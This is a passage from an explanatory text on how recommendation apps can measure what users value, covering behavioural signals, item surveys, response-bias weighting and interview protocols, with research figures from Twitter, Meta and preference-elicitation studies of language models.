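Even if no single behaviour is reliable, an operator might still learn something from many behaviours combined. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation. They try to estimate the probability that a user valued an item from everything the user did with it. To do this, they need one behaviour whose meaning they already know, which they call the *anchor*. For Twitter, they chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

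As a simplified example, suppose users of Ruth's app don't want half of the videos they see, and press "show me less" on 1% of all videos. If they press it only on unwanted videos, they press it on 2% of those. Suppose they also pressed it on 80 of 10,000 videos they had clicked. At a rate of 2%, 80 presses imply 4,000 unwanted videos, so users valued the other 60%. If 10,000 saved videos drew only 20 presses, the same calculation implies 1,000 unwanted videos, so users valued 90%. The operator can therefore use the button to decide how much weight to give clicks and saves, even though users rarely press it.

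The real model also has to account for how behaviours depend on one another, since nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it. The researchers drew these dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. They fitted it to three days of data on the notifications Twitter sent to millions of users. The model started from an assumed 50% chance that a user valued a notification. A click raised that estimate to 65%, watching a video to 77%, following a link to 84% and replying to 93%.

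Two earlier versions had failed. One assumed that all the behaviours were independent apart from their shared link to value, and it produced negative probabilities for almost all of them. Another left out the fact that people often open a notification before they dismiss it, so a click *lowered* the estimate to 32%. To see why in the simplified arithmetic, suppose people dismiss 140 of 10,000 opened notifications. If they dismiss 2% of unwanted notifications, 7,000 were unwanted. But people who have opened a tweet know what is in it, and if they dismiss 4% of the unwanted ones, only 3,500 were unwanted.

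The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that, once the model has accounted for clicking and opening, users dismiss things they don't want at the same rate whatever else they did. This would be wrong for someone who replies to an infuriating tweet instead of dismissing it, and every such person makes replies look more valuable than they are.

There are other reasons for caution. To estimate how often people click or open notifications they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They call this a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value. They also judged the model mainly by whether its results looked sensible, and had already rejected two versions whose results didn't,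 so sensible results from the third were to be expected.

Later evidence gives some reason to doubt the figure for replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared these with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. The average correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans for reposts, and 0.25 and 0.22 for likes. For replies it was close to zero, at −0.07 and 0.06. Yet the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

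The sample was small, with 961 usable engagements from 149 people, and only about 65 of those engagements seem to have been replies. Holding the general values a post expresses is also not the same as wanting to see it. But the finding fits the idea that people often reply in order to disagree.

An anchor also defines what counts as value in the model. If the anchor is a dismissal button, value means roughly "not the sort of thing people dismiss", and Ruth would never have dismissed the gold-coin lecture. In a cascade, the operator can instead use survey answers and interview verdicts, which are better anchors.

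### Twitter's ranking against users' own answers

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of how well ranking by predicted behaviour gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Some people took part more than once, up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

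Participants then rated all the tweets from both feeds in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and their own reaction to it, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent). The differences below are in standard deviations, measured against the chronological feed.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
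| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |

The algorithm made people a little happier, but it increased the anger in their feeds about eight times as much as it increased their desire to see the content.

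The researchers also used the answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people apparently object mainly to anger aimed at them.

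This is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but it isn't evidence about considered preferences. Participants judged about twenty tweets in half an hour, so they can't have thought long about any of them. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. And the chronological feed isn't a neutral standard, because Twitter's algorithm influences whom people decide to follow.

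### The case for behaviour

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue that recommenders should rely more on what users say, but they concede that behavioural data is plentiful, takes no extra effort from users, and predicts very well what they will do next. They quote an engineer with experience at Netflix as saying that behavioural data works better than explicit ratings "almost always".

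Behavioural data also covers people who never answer questions. If 2% of users fill in surveys, the app must rely on behaviour alone to extend their answers to the other 98%.

Behaviour also reflects real trade-offs. Ruth gives up forty minutes to watch the university lecture, but she gives up nothing by praising it in an interview. If she asks for lectures every Sunday and then watches cookery programmes every Thursday for a year, the cookery programmes are also evidence of what she wants. Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when people say one thing and do another. The user may not understand what they want, in which case the app should go by their behaviour. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case going by it would reinforce it.

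Clicks can't show which explanation is right. Neil Hunt of Netflix similarly said in a 2014 talk that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not separate those who got something out of the service from those who were addicted to it. The best argument for behaviour therefore supports using it as evidence but doesn't justify making it the goal.

### Users who know the app is watching

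All of this assumes that people click on an item because of the item itself. But many people know that an app learns from what they do, and they adjust their behaviour to influence it. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a week of similar ones.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually picked every song at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they believed.

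Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as those who thought that listening time mattered. The researchers had also told half of the participants, chosen at random, that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This changed behaviour on almost every measure too, which suggests that participants weren't just taking a hint from the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they also changed their behaviour on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some kept separate accounts for different moods, and others used a private browsing window for things they didn't want the algorithm to learn from.

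Data that an operator collects under one ranking may therefore be misleading under another. If Ruth's app announces that saves now count for more, people will start saving different videos, and last month's model of what a save means will be out of date.

Someone who skips a song to protect next week's recommendations has thought about what they want from the service, which most clicks don't involve. Such strategic behaviour may therefore be better evidence about the feed Ruth would choose on reflection, even though it is worse evidence about whether she would enjoy a video now. However, the log doesn't record whether a click was strategic.

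### Choosing which signals to keep

An app can use a behavioural signal as evidence, by feeding it into the model that predicts survey answers, or as a goal, by giving it a weight in the ranking formula. A signal should have to meet a much higher standard before the app uses it as a goal.

Almost anything is worth keeping as evidence, including angry replies, because a model can learn what it means from the people who also answered questions. The meaning often depends on context. In the Twitter notification model, spending a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen implied a 91% chance that the user valued the notification. If the user was already in the app when they clicked the notification, the chance was only 64%, probably because they would have stayed anyway. A model that gives time spent a fixed weight can't account for this difference.

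Combining a click with what follows it can also help. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes "tolerance", in which people click out of curiosity, realise they aren't interested, and carry on for a while anyway. Most systems record this as a success. When a large video platform stopped treating such clicks as ordinary signs of interest, the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%.

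For goals, there is a useful rule in Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*. They start from how much more often people perform an action on an item they would value on reflection than on one they would value less. They also consider how much random error there is in the app's predictions of that action. If the errors for different actions are independent, the best weights for users are:

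weight of an action ∝ (difference between better and worse items) / (variance of the prediction error)

Suppose users are 6 percentage points more likely to save the better of two lectures, and 4 points more likely to finish it. People rarely save anything, so the app predicts saves less accurately, with a typical error of 4 points against 2 for finishing. Dividing each difference by the square of its error gives a weight of 6/16 = 0.375 for saving and 4/4 = 1 for finishing, so finishing should get well over twice the weight. This makes the argument that behaviour is plentiful more precise, since a rare signal has to be much more faithful than a common one to deserve the same weight.

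Milli and colleagues tried the rule on a dataset of links shared on Facebook, using each month's data to rank the next month's links. The rule produced more value than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored the error, and the top links contained less misinformation. They had to assume that the "love" reaction shows value, so the test is better evidence of how well the rule handles noise than of what users want.

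In their model, how easily creators can manipulate a signal doesn't affect users, because two competing creators put in equal effort and their efforts cancel out. That seems optimistic for Ruth's app, where the gold-coin seller has far more reason to beg for likes than the university. An operator should be wary of giving much weight to any signal a creator can get just by asking.

The operator has to use the upper stages of the cascade to estimate how much each signal differs between better and worse items. The operator can take a few thousand videos that users have judged in surveys, and a smaller number from interviews, and compare how often people clicked, finished, saved or dismissed the ones they stood by and the ones they didn't. To decide whether a signal is useful as evidence, the operator fits the prediction model with and without it and checks whether including it improves predictions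 for users whose answers weren't used to fit the model.

Both checks should be run separately for different groups of users, since a reply may mean one thing from a Democrat and another from a Republican. They also need repeating whenever the ranking changes or users find out what it rewards. If people, like Ruth, click more often on lectures they later reject than on ones they stand by, the app should remove clicks from the ranking formula but keep logging them.

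## Asking follow-up questions and running surveys

An operator who wants to know which clicks users would endorse on reflection has to ask some of them. Meta's reason for asking Facebook users is that some like a post and then tell the app they want to see fewer posts of that kind. An item survey, a short question to a user about one item they were shown, can catch such cases. Answering takes a few seconds, but most people ignore the question.

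### Whom to ask, and about which video

The app should choose at random which users to survey. If it put a "Was this worthwhile?" button under every video, most of the answers would come from a few keen users, and creators would ask their followers to press it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* names both problems and treats randomness as an advantage of surveys. The gold-coin seller can beg for likes, but he can't easily get his followers to answer a question that most of them will never see.

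The app should also choose the video at random. Asking only about videos that people finished, which they know best, would leave out everything they gave up on. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes a survey that could appear after any video in the feed, whether the user had watched, liked or skipped it.

Even then, the survey covers only videos the app showed. If the ranking hides long lectures from people like Ruth, those people will never be asked about long lectures. One remedy is to put a few randomly chosen videos into some feeds and ask about those more often than usual. The operator knows how much more often it asked, so it can correct for this afterwards. If it was ten times as likely to ask about these videos, it gives each answer about them a tenth of the weight.

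A platform might also need to sample unevenly, collecting extra answers where its prediction model is weak. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop behind *What We Know* raised this possibility, having found that the same model did better on some subjects than others (their example was cats versus politics), or for some users than others.

### When to ask, and in what words

Platforms often ask their questions straight away. Bakhshi and colleagues wanted users to answer while the experience was fresh, and put a playable thumbnail of the video above the question as a reminder. Asking this early is sensible for finding out whether Ruth enjoyed the short lecture, but there is reason to wait before asking what she would want on reflection, because she hasn't yet tried to explain inflation to anyone and found that she can't.

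Some platforms ask about a session at the start of the next one, and an app could ask about a single video then too. But people who disliked the last session enough to delete the app won't see the question, so the operator has to send some delayed questions by email. The operator can also randomise the delay, asking some people at once, some at their next visit and some after five days. If ratings of economics lectures fall over the five days and ratings of cookery programmes don't, the operator can discount immediate ratings of the lectures.

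Small changes in wording can matter as much as the delay. Workshop participants had often seen large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has dealt with this by offering one bad option, "not good", and four favourable ones ranging from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

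Before launching their survey, Bakhshi and colleagues tested the question on eight Americans in think-aloud sessions of about half an hour. They asked each person what the question meant, which video they had in mind, how they chose a rating, and whether the options were easy to choose from. Seven of the eight could reliably tell the question apart from two similar ones. Eight people are enough to show that a question is confusing, but not that users in the survey's 18 countries all understood it the same way. The makers of Ruth's app might learn from a test like this that some people read "Did this explain what you wanted to know?" as a question about whether the speaker was clear, as the gold-coin seller was.

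Operators may also be tempted to choose a question's wording for the results it produces. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* notes that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen for that correlation are weak independent evidence that users want misinformation ranked lower, even though it may well deserve to be. Before looking at what the answers correlate with, the operator should pick the question that best fits its written definition of considered preference.

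Neither the workshop's paper nor Meta's accounts give a limit on how often to ask, so an operator has to find one by experiment. Suppose 4% of users answer a monthly question, 2% answer a weekly one and 0.2% answer a daily one. Over a month, 1,000 users would give about 40, 80 and 60 answers. Asking daily would annoy people seven times as often as asking weekly and produce fewer answers, mostly from people unusually patient with surveys. The experiment should also check whether people who are asked more often start tapping the same option every time or use the app less.

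### People who don't answer

Suppose the app asks 100,000 users about a video that satisfied half of them. If 2% of the satisfied users answer and 1% of the others do, the app gets 1,000 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones, and would estimate that 67% of users were satisfied. This error is called response bias, and it arises because people who answer differ from people who don't. Asking ten million users would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 67% instead of the correct 50%.

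The usual correction is to weight each answer by one divided by that person's chance of answering. Each satisfied answer then counts as 1/0.02 = 50 people and each dissatisfied one as 1/0.01 = 100 people. That makes 50,000 of each, so the estimate is the correct 50%.

The operator doesn't know those two chances, because it doesn't know how many of the people who didn't answer were satisfied. It can only estimate each person's chance of answering from things it knows about everybody, such as their age, their country and how often they open the app. Whether that estimate is good enough depends on why people answer.

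Suppose half of the 100,000 are regular users, of whom 80% were satisfied, and half are occasional users, of whom 20% were satisfied. The operator weights the answers by each group's response rate.

| Who is more likely to answer | Survey reports | After weighting | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users (2%, against 1% for occasional users), whatever they thought of the video | 60% | 50% | 50% |
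| Satisfied users (2%, against 1% for the others), however often they use the app | 67% | 61% | 50% |

In the first case, weighting removes all the bias. In the second, 1.8% of regular users and 1.2% of occasional users answer. Weighting by these rates stops regular users from counting too much, but within each group satisfied people are still twice as likely to answer, and the operator can't see this in its records. If satisfaction were unrelated to how often people used the app, weighting would have left the estimate at 67%.

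Bakhshi and colleagues used a more refined version of this method, called covariate balancing propensity scores, which chooses weights to make the people who answered resemble the wider group in characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform. After weighting, the remaining difference in each was below a tenth of a standard deviation. Checking this is good practice, but the second case in the table would also pass, since regular users get exactly half of the total weight, and its estimate is still 11 points too high. The researchers also trimmed extreme weights, because otherwise one person with a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering would count as 10,000 people.

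An operator can look for the hidden kind of bias by following up with some of the people who didn't answer the survey. In the second case, 98,500 people didn't answer, and just under half of them were satisfied. The operator could pick 1,000 of them at random and try much harder to reach them, with reminders or a payment. If most reply, the operator will see that they are less satisfied than the people who answered the first time, and can combine the two groups' results, weighting each by the group's true size. If only 2% reply, the operator has the same problem again.

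For ranking, response bias can be less serious than these figures suggest. If satisfied users are twice as likely to answer about every video, a video that satisfied a share *s* of its viewers will get a reported share of:

2*s*/(1 + *s*)

This always rises with *s*, so a video that satisfied 60% of viewers (reported as 75%) still ranks above one that satisfied 50% (reported as 67%). The ranking can go wrong when the bias differs between videos. Suppose the university lecture satisfied 60% of its viewers, and the disappointed ones were just as willing to answer as the rest. Its reported figure is then 60%, so the short lecture ranks above it with a reported 67%, although it satisfied only 50%. An operator with a limited budget for following up with users who don't answer should therefore spread it over different kinds of video rather than spend it all on one accurate average.

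### From a few answers to everyone's ranking

After weighting the answers, the platform trains a model to predict how a user would have answered about a video if the app had asked. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the workshop paper, for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Stray admitted that guessing people's answers to a survey they never took "sounds ridiculous", but said it is the same technology as guessing whether they will click.

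What makes it practical with so few answers is that the platform has already learned a great deal from clicks and viewing. As in the Reels system described earlier, the new model can take the main ranking model's predictions as its inputs, so it only has to learn how much each one says about the survey answer. The simplest version is a logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a weight on each and converts the total into a probability:

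*p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + Σ (weight of prediction *i* × prediction *i*)

Suppose Ruth's app makes three predictions for each video, and fitting the model to past survey answers gives weights of 2 for finishing, 10 for saving and −20 for tapping "show me less", with *b* = −1.

| | Chance she finishes it | Chance she saves it | Chance she taps "show me less" | *z* | Predicted chance of a good rating |
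|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 60% | 5% | 2% | 0.3 | 57% |
| University lecture | 30% | 15% | 1% | 0.9 | 71% |

The model has to learn only four numbers, which takes far fewer answers than learning Ruth's tastes from scratch. The same principle applies to real systems, though they have more inputs.

Platforms usually simplify survey answers before using them. Meta reduces its five-point Reels ratings to two categories, partly to remove noise. Bakhshi and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as yes and a 1 or 2 as no, and dropped the 3s because including them made the model worse at telling yes from no. But this means that users with no strong view either way have no influence on the model, even though a 3 is often a truthful answer.

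The prediction then has to enter the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues kept the existing score and adjusted it only at the extremes:

- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α;
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*);
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get positive answers from users. The lower threshold has a looser target of 60%, so up to 40% of the demoted videos would have got a positive answer. With these thresholds, neither of Ruth's lectures would move. A clip with a predicted chance of 20% would lose 0.18β. This cautious design suits a model that the operator trusts only for its confident predictions, but it doesn't help choose between two videos with middling predictions.

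Meta uses its Reels survey model both in the final ranking and in an earlier stage that picks candidate videos from the whole catalogue. The earlier use may matter more for someone like Ruth, because a bonus in the final ranking can't help the university lecture if the earlier stage has already discarded it.

None of these models is very accurate about a single video. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all videos satisfy their viewers and the model marks half of all videos as good, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the videos it marks as good satisfy their viewers, compared with 40% of the rest. A model this weak can't reliably predict whether a viewer will be satisfied with tonight's lecture, but it would still make a noticeable difference to a feed of several hundred videos.

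### What platforms have disclosed

The workshop brought together 18 people, including current staff from seven large platforms, for eight hours of off-the-record discussion. Five of the seven platforms said they already used item surveys. The organisers then matched each of the group's conclusions with any public evidence they could find. For item surveys, this includes a 2019 paper on how YouTube uses a neural network to predict survey responses and uses those predictions in its ranking, and a statement by Instagram that it predicts whether people would call a video entertaining or funny.

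A platform can use surveys in ranking and still give them little influence. In its public description of the Facebook feed, Meta lists predictions of "worth your time" survey answers among more than 100 models. It sorts the main models into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts, and puts these predictions in the second group, behind predictions of clicks, likes and viewing time. Survey predictions can still have a substantial effect where other signals do badly. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the same kind of prediction to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

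*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* says in its abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, but its support for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. The relevant section cites only the platforms' private correlations mentioned earlier, and says its authors know of no clear public evidence. A correlation could arise because people who like an app both rate its videos generously and keep opening it. The private evidence may be better than this, but outsiders can't check it.

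Meta's Reels results, published two years later, fill part of the gap. In live tests with more than 10 million users, ranking with the survey model produced 5.4% more high ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the tests ran. The ratings again come from the survey that Meta trained the model to predict.

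Platforms also ask people how satisfied they are with the platform as a whole, but the answers hardly change. When Facebook compared a major ranking change with the old system in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Feeds may still affect well-being, because an experiment on individuals misses effects on society and on what creators produce. But the results do show that an overall rating is nearly useless for deciding which of two lectures to rank higher. One platform at the workshop suggested asking about a session as a compromise, while the paper favours wider use of item surveys.

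### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues tried a question that is much more directly about retention. Right after a video, they asked users how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. They call the answer *retentive relevance*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they put this question and two better-known ones to separate samples of users on a large social media platform.

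The researchers first checked that the new question measured something related to the old ones without duplicating them. Its answers correlated with "worth your time" at 0.63 and with a question about matching the user's interests at 0.58. The new answers were closer to "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest for celebrities and fashion. The new answers also overlapped very little with likes, shares and other behaviour.

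The main test was whether an answer about one video helped predict the user's return the next day. A user counted as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. The researchers trained a model on 28 days of each user's history, that day's activity, the content and some demographic data, then added the survey answer and measured the change.

| Added to the model | Number of answers | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
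|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a statistically significant difference. A gain of five points from one tap is impressive, given how much data the model already had. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, comment or share did.

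People are unsurprisingly good at forecasting their own behaviour when asked. For a cascade, though, the forecast also has to be a judgment of value, and on that count the forecasting question is weaker than the two it beat. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can keep returning to an app that gives them hardly any net value, and could truthfully answer "very likely" every time. Ruth would probably give the same answer about the gold-coin seller. "Was this worth your time?" at least prompts her to think about what she gave up to watch the video, and its failure to predict tomorrow's visit is no reason to drop it. An operator who chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will end up asking about retention instead of value.

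The researchers then trained a model to predict the new answers for everyone and ran a 14-day experiment with the adjusted ranking described above.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

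(The paper calls these percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Sessions per user isn't a percentage, so the first reading seems more likely.)

Sessions rose by about three for every 10,000, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain. Complaints fell by much more, which is probably the better news for users, because fewer "not interested" taps means fewer people saw things they were willing to reject. The adjustment was deliberately mild, so small effects were to be expected.

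Two weeks may also be too short to judge long-run value, and the researchers say their results don't establish any effect on it. Facebook once removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years.

The question about interests added nothing to the prediction of next-day returns here, which seems to conflict with Meta's Reels work. Meta trained its Reels model on the same question and says the model improved retention. Both results could be true, because one rating of one video may barely help predict whether Ruth will open the app tomorrow, while a ranking that improves every video in her feed a little could still affect how often she comes back. Only a live experiment can test whether the ranking has that effect, and Meta hasn't published enough about its own experiment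 to settle the matter.

### Choosing a different question for each person

In all the surveys so far, everyone got the same question. Software could instead choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, as an interviewer would, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

One alternative is to let users volunteer what they want. In his 2024 interview with Hendrix, Stray expected that within a few years people would be able to tell their feeds what they wanted in plain words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported in October that Facebook users can now add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. But on most platforms only a few percent of users ever use the controls, and people can't volunteer what they don't know is relevant. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*,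 give the example of a pregnant woman who asks an AI assistant about a headache. She doesn't mention the pregnancy because she doesn't know that it rules out ibuprofen, so the assistant has to ask.

Language models have not always been good at this. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of questions, from mathematics to everyday social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about how the answer should be explained, such as avoiding jargon or offering reassurance. The model could ask up to five questions before answering, and the user replied truthfully but volunteered nothing. The researchers scored each final answer against the user's preferences and compared it with two others from the same model, a generic answer and one written with full knowledge of the preferences.

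Asking questions led to answers that suited users worse on average than generic ones in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%). The figure is a share of these combinations, though others have quoted it as a share of individual conversations. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and models that asked more tended to do better. Catering to preferences also made the answers less accurate. The models got 65.2% of the problems right with generic answers, 61.8% when they knew the preferences in advance and 60.1% when they had to ask.

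The 29.0% figure may well be out of date, because the models tested were from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. But the underlying mistake is easy to repeat. If a system asks one question and then changes its whole answer to fit the reply, it can spoil parts that were fine before.

Pep, a system built by Bose and colleagues, starts with a set of people whose preferences are all known and learns which preferences go together. It can then use a new user's answer to one question to predict their answers to many others.

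In a simple version, each user belongs to one of a few types. Suppose 40% of the app's users mainly want to learn and 60% mainly want to unwind. Asked whether they like a video to list its sources, 80% of the learners and 20% of the others say yes. Ruth says yes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a learner rises from 40% to:

(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

Suppose also that 70% of learners but only 10% of the others are happy with videos longer than half an hour. The chance that Ruth is happy with them has then risen from 34% to 54%, although nobody asked her about length. Pep can choose its next question by how much it would expect to learn about the user from the answer. A question that both types answer the same way would waste Ruth's time.

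The researchers tested Pep on four sets of problems from *PrefDisco*, again with simulated users and up to five questions. They scored the final answers on a scale where 0% means no better than a generic answer and 100% means as good as one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The figures below are averages over the four sets.

| How the system learned the user's preferences | Score |
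|---|---|
| A language model instructed to ask informative questions | 25% |
| A language model trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| No questions, just the average preferences of other users | 75.5% |
| Pep | 80.8% |

Pep did much better than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score for its final answer. More strikingly, using other people's average preferences, without asking the user anything, also beat reinforcement learning. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained this way had settled into asking every user the same questions, whatever they replied. Pep's five questions gained only about five points over using the average preferences.

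Most of that gain came from modelling which preferences go together. Pep closed 21% of the distance between the average-based answer and a perfect one when it picked questions at random, and 24% when it chose them carefully. Careful choice saved the user about one question. Pep's statistical model has around 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language model it beat. A language model still wrote the final answers, but it didn't choose the questions.

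A video app should copy two things: the comparison with asking nothing, and the use of complete answers from some people. Before Ruth's app shows anyone a set of five questions, the operator should check how well the app can do with the average answer of similar users, and count only the improvement over that as the benefit of asking. Complete answers would be harder for an app to get. Pep learned from simulated users whose every preference was on record, but an app would have to persuade real people to fill in a long questionnaire, and real people contradict themselves and change their minds.

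Pep also dealt with preferences about the style of an explanation, which its users already had. Bose and colleagues say their method doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered. Ruth could answer all five questions honestly, get a feed of well-sourced, plain-language lectures of the right length, and still give the gold-coin seller top marks, because none of the questions would have led her to look him up.

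## Interviews and supported deliberation

Supported deliberation means thinking something through with help, such as relevant facts, enough time and someone to ask useful questions. For example, an interviewer can look up the gold-coin seller with Ruth and then ask her again what she thinks of his lecture, whereas a survey only collects the opinion she already has. Supported deliberation is the most expensive stage of the cascade, so it is justified only if it produces information the other stages can't.

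### What an interview can learn

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both give the short lecture two stars out of five, Ruth because she has found out about the gold coins and her neighbour because he already knew the material. The app should show Ruth fewer sales pitches and her neighbour harder lectures, but their ratings are identical. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give a similar example of someone who says they like tennis articles, which could mean news of professional tournaments or advice on their own serve.

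Interviews can also uncover conflicts between wishes. Ruth wants to understand the economy, and she wants to stop thinking at ten in the evening. If she rates both lectures and cookery programmes highly, the app has no basis for choosing between them. When an interviewer asks, she may say that she wants lectures before nine and nothing demanding afterwards, which is a rule the app can follow.

Ruth may also have preferences about her own habits. She may watch three cookery programmes in a row and like each of them, but wish she had gone to bed after the first. Surveys about single programmes would produce three good ratings. A survey could include a question about bedtime if its designer had thought of it, but an interviewer can follow up on whatever Ruth mentions.

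There is some evidence that follow-up questions draw out more reasons. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 American survey-takers about immigration and tariffs. Some explained their position in answer to one fixed question, while others talked to an AI interviewer that could ask around three follow-up questions. Those who talked to the AI gave on average 0.75 more reasons about immigration and 0.63 more about tariffs.

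### A thirty-minute protocol

The comparison of four videos from one Thursday evening can be extended to a week of viewing.

| Minutes | What happens | What the interviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ruth looks through everything she watched in the past week and describes one evening in detail | What she was hoping for when she opened the app |
| 5–12 | She rates six videos from 1 to 5 for whether they were worth her time | Her first ratings and her reasons |
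| 12–18 | She gets the same kinds of facts about each video, and help with looking up anything else | The facts she saw or asked for |
| 18–23 | She rates the videos again and picks the one she would have wanted first, if any | Her second ratings, and her choice or a tie |
| 23–28 | She explains what changed her mind, which of her wishes conflict, and what she would change about her habits | A reason for each change |
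| 28–30 | She reads a short summary and corrects it | The corrected summary |

As with the surveys, the app should pick the six videos at random, including one or two that Ruth scrolled past. Interviewers commonly start with a particular evening, because people describe events more reliably than they describe themselves.

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) gives instructions that work for both human and AI interviewers. The interviewer asks one question at a time, asks for examples, and never suggests an answer, "not even a broad theme". Follow-ups can be as simple as "Why is this important to you?" At the end, the respondent grades how well the interview describes their views, which Ruth could do when she checks the summary.

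The facts are harder to handle. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on an AI interviewing system, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, presupposes something or passes judgment on an answer. Bringing up the gold coins is leading by that definition, but the interviewer has to do it. Someone who doesn't conduct the interviews should therefore write the facts in advance, under the same headings for every video: who made it, what they sell, whether the main claims have sources, and what else was available on the subject. The headings should be the same because investigating only the gold-coin seller would make him look worse than a professor who sells a textbook.

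Three lines of Ruth's record might look like this:

| Video | First rating | Main fact supplied | Second rating | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Real Reason Prices Never Come Down" | 5 | The speaker sells gold coins and gives no source for his main figures | 2 | He wants her worried enough to buy some |
| University lecture, which she skipped | No view | The part about prices takes fifteen minutes and cites its sources | 4 | She would have watched just that part |
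| Cookery programme | 4 | The presenter sells the pans he uses | 4 | She watches to unwind and doesn't need a pan |

Both the lecturer and the cook have something to sell, but this matters to Ruth only when she is relying on the speaker for advice. The operator would have found this very hard to guess from ratings that were all fives. It can now label every lecture in the catalogue whose speaker sells what he recommends, and check whether the label predicts when other people change their minds.

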